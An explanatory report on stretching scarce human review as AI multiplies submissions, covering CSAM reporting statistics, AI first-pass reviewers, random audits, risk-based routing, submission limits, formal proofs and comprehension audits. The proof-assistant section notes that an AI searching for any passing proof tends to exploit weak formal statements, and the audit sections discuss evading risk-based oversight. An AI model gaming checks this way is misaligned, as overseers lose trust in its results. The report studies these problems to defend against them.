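The number of mistakes that stand also depends on appeals. Suppose moderators make 100 mistakes and appeals correct 30, leaving 70. An AI that makes 13% fewer mistakes would make 87, and appeals would have to correct at least 17 of them for users to be no worse off. If the same model also decides the appeals, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes, whereas different moderators make somewhat different ones.

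### Reports of child abuse material

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation, and passes the reports to police around the world. US law requires companies to report such material when they become aware of it. In 2025 the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. That is about 58,000 a day, close to the number of flags in the earlier example. NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 of the year's reports as urgent, or about one in 400.

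CyberTipline reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon AI Services, which sent more than 1.1 million reports about suspected material in AI training data. None of them contained information about an offender or victim that police could act on. The other AI-linked reports, more than 400,000, were about six times the 2024 total but only about 2% of everything the CyberTipline received in 2025, excluding Amazon's reports. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, roughly half of those 400,000 lacked enough information to tell how anyone had used AI.

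The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline, counts images instead of reports. Between January and June 2026 it found 6,310 images of child sexual abuse made with AI, which was already 40% above its total for the whole of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Image counts are better evidence than report counts that the amount of this material is growing, although a hotline can also find more by searching harder.

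NCMEC copes with the volume by sorting reports before police investigate them. It labels a report a "referral" if it contains enough for police to work with, usually including details about the user and a possible location. It labels a report "informational" if it contains less than that, or if many people have already reported the image. More than a tenth of the technology companies' reports in 2025 contained too little information to establish where the offense took place.

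Software also spares staff from looking at the same files repeatedly. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent were unique. Once an analyst has labeled a file, the system recognizes its hash whenever someone reports it again. Analysts review a file at least three times before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with companies.

A newly generated image matches nothing on any list of known images, so a person has to look at it first. AI can therefore add more work than its share of reports suggests. Companies could help by marking AI-generated files, which NCMEC's form has allowed since October 2023. From 2023 to 2025, companies marked about 11,000 files, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000. The label helps police decide which reports to investigate first.

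Companies have little reason to hold back weak reports, since police and NCMEC do most of the sorting. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, state officials called many of Meta's reports "trash". Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law for the excess (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). The law probably explains part of it, but companies also decide how much useful information to include. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance, and in early 2026 it saw significant improvements from Amazon AI Services, Grindr and X.AI.

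## Ways to make scarce review go further

Journals, patent offices and software projects are trying or considering ways to save reviewers' time, as NCMEC does by sorting reports before police see them. The test for each measure is how many good and bad candidates reviewers accept per hour of human time, including time spent on the measure itself.

### Letting an AI reviewer go first

An AI reviewer can choose which candidates a person reads, or comment on them to help the person decide. Choosing takes less accuracy than most people would expect.

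*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether language models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, as judged by experts. LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, accepted every sound proposal but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt, it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. Even then, it would be a poor judge on its own, because if 20% of proposals were sound, only about 30% of those it accepted would be sound.

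It could still help the overloaded reviewer from the earlier examples, who receives 100 candidates a day, 20 of them good, and has time to read 20. The table applies the model's error rates to those 100 candidates. The reviewer reads 20 randomly chosen candidates that the model lets through, and accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones unless stated otherwise.

| First pass | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision |
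|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 1.6 | 69% |
| Model with standard prompt | 3.8 | 1.6 | 70% |
| Model with harsher prompt | 5.3 | 1.4 | 79% |
| Harsher prompt, reviewer accepts 30% of bad ones | 5.3 | 4.2 | 56% |

With the harsher prompt, the reviewer finds almost 50% more good candidates in the same time. The last row shows what could go wrong if the bad candidates that get past the model also fool people, or if the reviewer checks less carefully because the model has already approved them. Iyengar found that AI judges often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them won't necessarily fix this.

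Field evidence on AI reviewers comes mostly from tools that comment on code. GitHub launched one, Copilot Reviewer, in February 2025. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who started using it with 1,902 who didn't, over about 975,000 pull requests. Maintainers who used it then reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Copilot may have written some of the extra comments, which a person then has to read.

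Some of the additional work came from contributors. They sent more pull requests in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but then sent fewer than contributors in the comparison group. Pull requests from bots kept increasing, though most of these bots followed fixed rules to make routine changes and were not AI agents. People's pull requests also became smaller, with 14% fewer added lines and 34% fewer files, which probably made them easier to review.

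Copilot-reviewed pull requests from people merged slightly faster. At any given moment, an open one was about 4% more likely to merge than a pull request without a Copilot review. Copilot-reviewed pull requests from bots were 21.5% less likely to merge. But the comparison group mixed pull requests from people and bots, so the figure for bots may mostly reflect how projects treat them. Maintainers also chose when to start using Copilot, and some may have started because they expected more work.

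Xu and colleagues measured workload and speed but not how many bugs got through. A pull request could merge faster because Copilot helped the maintainer understand it, or because the maintainer saw Copilot's approval and stopped reading.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects that moved from human review to review with AI models and then AI agents. Reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, tended to reach decisions faster, at least in projects that adopted AI gradually or took up agents quickly. Review quality didn't consistently improve. These are correlations, and projects may give agents the simpler changes. Faster decisions without a loss of quality would still help a project with a long queue, but a shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean people spent less time reviewing.

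### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

To judge a research proposal, a reviewer has to predict whether the work is worth doing, whereas they can test a program by running it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make this prediction for AI safety research. They had a model write the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and whose scorers felt strongly confident. For each pair, an AI model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

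The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and human researchers would match an estimated 77%. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so Fable 5 may be barely better than chance.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this kind of judgment, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. General ability therefore seems to predict it poorly, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the models.

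Fable 5 did better when the two proposals addressed different research questions, matching the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs. If those pairs are all part of the main test, it matched the researchers on only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals on the same question give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. A funder who asked for proposals on one topic would have to make this kind of comparison.

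The human figure of 77% is also higher than a funder should expect from one expert reading quickly. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion when they felt strongly confident, and to 77% once only pairs with a clear gap in scores were counted. Some of the early disagreement arose because someone had misread a proposal.

A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time or web access might well help the models, but a first pass is useful only if it is quick, so the test is a reasonable imitation of one. The test's labels record what researchers preferred, not how the research turned out, so a model could be right when it disagrees with the labels.

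Until models do clearly better than chance, a funder shouldn't let them decide which proposals nobody reads.

### Random audits and risk-based routing

A company that can't review everything can check a random sample to find out how much bad work is getting through. If a share *d* of items is defective, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one defect is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*.

If 2% of changes are defective, a random sample of 150 has a 1 − 0.98^150, or 95%, chance of including at least one defective change. The total number of changes hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 150 checks work about as well for a million changes as for ten thousand. This makes random audits attractive when AI increases the volume of work.

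The same 150 checks do much less to find rare defects.

| Share defective | Chance that 150 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 53% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | about 30,000 |

If one change in 10,000 contains a catastrophic security hole, an audit of 150 changes will almost certainly miss it. A clean audit shows only that the defect rate is probably below 2%. That may be low enough for typographical errors, but not for faults that could each expose millions of passwords.

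The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every defect in the sample. At the 2% defect rate, an auditor who notices half of them would have a 78% chance of finding at least one, and would need about 300 checks to get back to 95%.

Finding defects in a sample doesn't fix the ones outside it. Suppose a company merges 10,000 changes, of which 200 are defective. An audit of 150 changes would find about three defects and leave about 197. The audit is worth the effort if those three lead the company to improve its process or search for similar faults.

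Audits can also make people check their own work, but the penalty has to be large if few changes are audited. In this example, each change has a 1.5% chance of being audited. If someone would save an hour by not checking a change they know is defective, they would have to lose more than about 67 hours when an auditor caught it to deter them.

*Risk-based routing* sends the changes most likely to cause harm to a careful reviewer. Suppose a risk score puts half of the 200 defects among the riskiest 1,000 changes. Checking 150 of those changes would find about 15 defects, five times as many as a random audit. But the company would learn nothing about the other 9,000 changes, which contain the other 100 defects. If it used 120 checks on risky changes and 30 on a random sample of the rest, it would still find about 12 defects. And if the score became so unreliable that 10% of the supposedly safe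 changes were defective, the 30 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one defect.

The score should also take account of how much harm a defect would do. A useful measure is

expected harm prevented per hour = chance of a defect × harm × chance of catching it / hours per review.

Suppose a change to a help page has a 5% chance of a defect that does 1 unit of harm, and takes five minutes to review. A change to the login code has a 0.5% chance of a defect that does 1,000 units of harm, and takes half an hour to review. If the reviewer is equally likely to catch either defect, an hour spent reviewing login code prevents, on average, about 17 times as much harm as an hour spent on help pages, even though a login change is only a tenth as likely to have a defect.

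Routing is the better defense against rare, severe faults, because a random audit would rarely reach the login code if few changes touched it. Routing fails when the danger is somewhere nobody thought to look. A harmless-looking change to a test can let later faults through, and an attacker who knows the scoring rules can make a dangerous change look routine. So the company needs to keep some random checks and avoid announcing which changes it will examine.

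### Limiting or pricing submissions

Reviewers can also reduce the number of candidates they receive, most simply by charging a fee. Suppose acceptance is worth $100 to a submitter, and reviewers accept 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. Submitting a good candidate is then worth $90 on average and a bad one $10, so a $20 fee should discourage people from submitting work they know is bad. The fee won't stop someone who believes an AI's invented bug report, and it might drive away volunteers, who gain little from having their work accepted.

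Naito objects that a fee high enough to matter to a rich company would exclude many people. The Flow-by-Flow proposal therefore requires heavy users to give up time instead of money. It is meant for institutions where anyone can submit work and no program can determine whether it is correct.

The institution first caps its reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. It finds the workload at which errors start to increase and sets the cap below that level. This protects the quality of review when submissions surge, because reviewers don't have to rush. The queue can still grow, so the institution must also limit what enters it.

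Each submitter with a verified identity gets an allowance of ordinary submissions. A program estimates how much work a submission will take to review by counting features such as pages, claims and references. It divides each count by the median for submissions from a fixed period, ideally before generative AI became common. It treats any result below 1 as 1, raises each result to a chosen weight and multiplies them together. With equal weights of 1, a patent application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

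Anyone who exceeds the allowance or the score threshold has to wait at an office that checks their identity, for

waiting time = base time × score / threshold,

or for the base time if the score is below the threshold. With a base time of two hours and a threshold of 1, the application that scored 8 would require 16 hours of waiting. An AI can write 100,000 applications for almost nothing, but under this rule somebody would have to wait 100,000 times.

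Submitters bear most of the burden, but not equally. People with disabilities and people who live far from an office would find the waiting hardest, while a company could pay employees to do it. Waiting would not deter valuable submissions. Naito calculates that if an application is worth 10,000, an hour of waiting costs 30 and the multiplier is 2, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the applicant. People who stay within the limits avoid this wait but may still spend a long time in the ordinary queue.

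Nobody has implemented Flow-by-Flow, so the evidence that it would work comes from 100,000 simulations with assumed parameters, which compare it with only hiring and training more reviewers. In the median case, load exceeds capacity after eight years with Flow-by-Flow and after five without it. Flow-by-Flow did better in 91% of the simulations. But when Naito assumed that the score cuts load by only half at first and stops working within five years, Flow-by-Flow did better in 20% and worse in 31%. It can do worse because Naito assumes that running it takes resources away from hiring.

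With Flow-by-Flow, half of the demand still exceeds capacity by the tenth year in the median simulation, compared with 82% without it. Naito describes it as a way to gain time and doesn't recommend the waiting rule in its current form. Journals and private platforms could try the cap, the score and a limit on submissions first.

Patent offices have tried similar charges. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, so examiners may have saved less work than the lower count suggests. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application, at most five of them independent, in 2007 but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

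Simple limits on the number of submissions are easier to introduce. In 2026, the preprint server arXiv adopted a limit of two submissions per person per month, and STOC limits authors to five papers. Such limits mainly affect people who submit a lot, and they can't stop growth from new authors. They also encourage people to put more into each submission. In Naito's simulations, a limit on numbers keeps the review load within capacity for all 30 years, but only if submissions don't become harder to review.

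Producers can also limit themselves, for instance by using a stopping rule when they generate many versions, but they have little reason to unless they bear some of the burden of review.

### Work that a machine can check

A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The false acceptance rate for the formal statement is therefore close to zero. The checking program could still have a bug. The proof could also rely on an unproved assumption, but a reviewer can have Lean list the assumptions it uses.

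With a false acceptance rate this low, an AI can make thousands of attempts without much raising the chance of accepting a bad proof. The limit that ordinary tests place on repeated attempts almost disappears, and the share of accepted proofs that are correct stays high even if nearly all attempts are bad.

But someone still has to confirm that the formal statement says what people intended. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, 3 − 5 equals 0. If a programmer represents an account balance as a natural number, a proof that it never goes below zero is valid even if the software lets customers withdraw money they don't have. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order, so the requirement also has to say that the output contains all the items the program received.

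If 5% of formal statements don't match what people intended, about 5% of accepted proofs will establish the wrong thing, however reliable the checker is. The share could be higher, because a statement that is accidentally too weak is often easier to prove. An AI that searches for any proof that passes is therefore likely to find such mistakes, even if it isn't looking for them.

How much human time this saves depends on how many candidate proofs share a statement. Suppose an expert needs two hours to check a statement. If an AI makes 1,000 attempts to prove it, the expert spends about seven seconds per attempt. If 1,000 authors each submit a proof of a different theorem, experts need 2,000 hours to check the statements. That is probably still much less time than checking the proofs by hand, but it grows with the number of submissions. Conferences like STOC would also have to judge whether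 a theorem matters and whether its author understands it.

Tests and structured evidence leave more for people to judge.

| Type of check | What a machine can establish | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what people intended |
| Tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Whether the tests cover the important cases, and whether the code is clear |
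| Structured evidence | The cited source or data exists | Whether it supports the claim |

Tests take much less effort to write than formal proofs, and they work for programs whose full requirements nobody has written down. One set of tests can check any number of candidates. But maintainers may still reject code that passes its tests, as in METR's study.

Structured evidence suits work that no program can check, such as a historical argument or a medical recommendation. A diagram like Ma's blueprint could save reviewers time. But it doesn't lower the false acceptance rate by itself, and could raise it if reviewers take a citation as a sign that the claim is right, as some physicians using CORA did.

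The best choice therefore depends on how precisely people can say what they want. They can write an exact requirement for a sorting program in a few lines. Proof assistants won't help with a cover letter or a moderation decision, because people can't write an exact requirement for what makes one good or fair.

### Comprehension audits

A company can have software that passes every check but that none of its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to prevent this at the leading AI companies. Independent experts would question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they understand it.

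The auditors choose a "contribution", such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, which may consist of many pull requests. They study the code and records before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. Each important part must have at least one team member who can explain it. Nobody has to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what experts generally understand.

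The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team shows it understands the work. After repeated failures, the whole unit would have to stop releasing anything and withdraw earlier releases. Teams can appeal, and the company mustn't punish individuals for a poor result.

A team that knows it may have to explain its work has a reason to read what the AI wrote, and this effect might matter more than the audits themselves. Experiments on accountability suggest that people check automation more carefully when they feel responsible for how they use it.

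No company has tried the proposal. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of 22 audits. If 10% of contributions would fail, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, or 68% if the auditors recognized only half of the teams that lacked understanding. Fewer audits would be needed to reveal a more widespread problem. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

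The pilot would take an estimated 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, or about half an hour per pull request for a contribution made up of 100 pull requests. This is feasible for a sample but not for everything a company produces, and the auditors need to be about as expert as the people they question. Few independent organizations have such people, and those that do may hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access.

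The pilot also couldn't show whether the audits measure understanding well. If every team passed, the staff might understand their work, or the questions might be too easy. One way to find out would be to include some teams that had deliberately not read the code, without telling the auditors which ones, and see whether those teams failed. Even a reliable audit would test understanding, not correctness, because a team can explain its design clearly and still have missed a bug.
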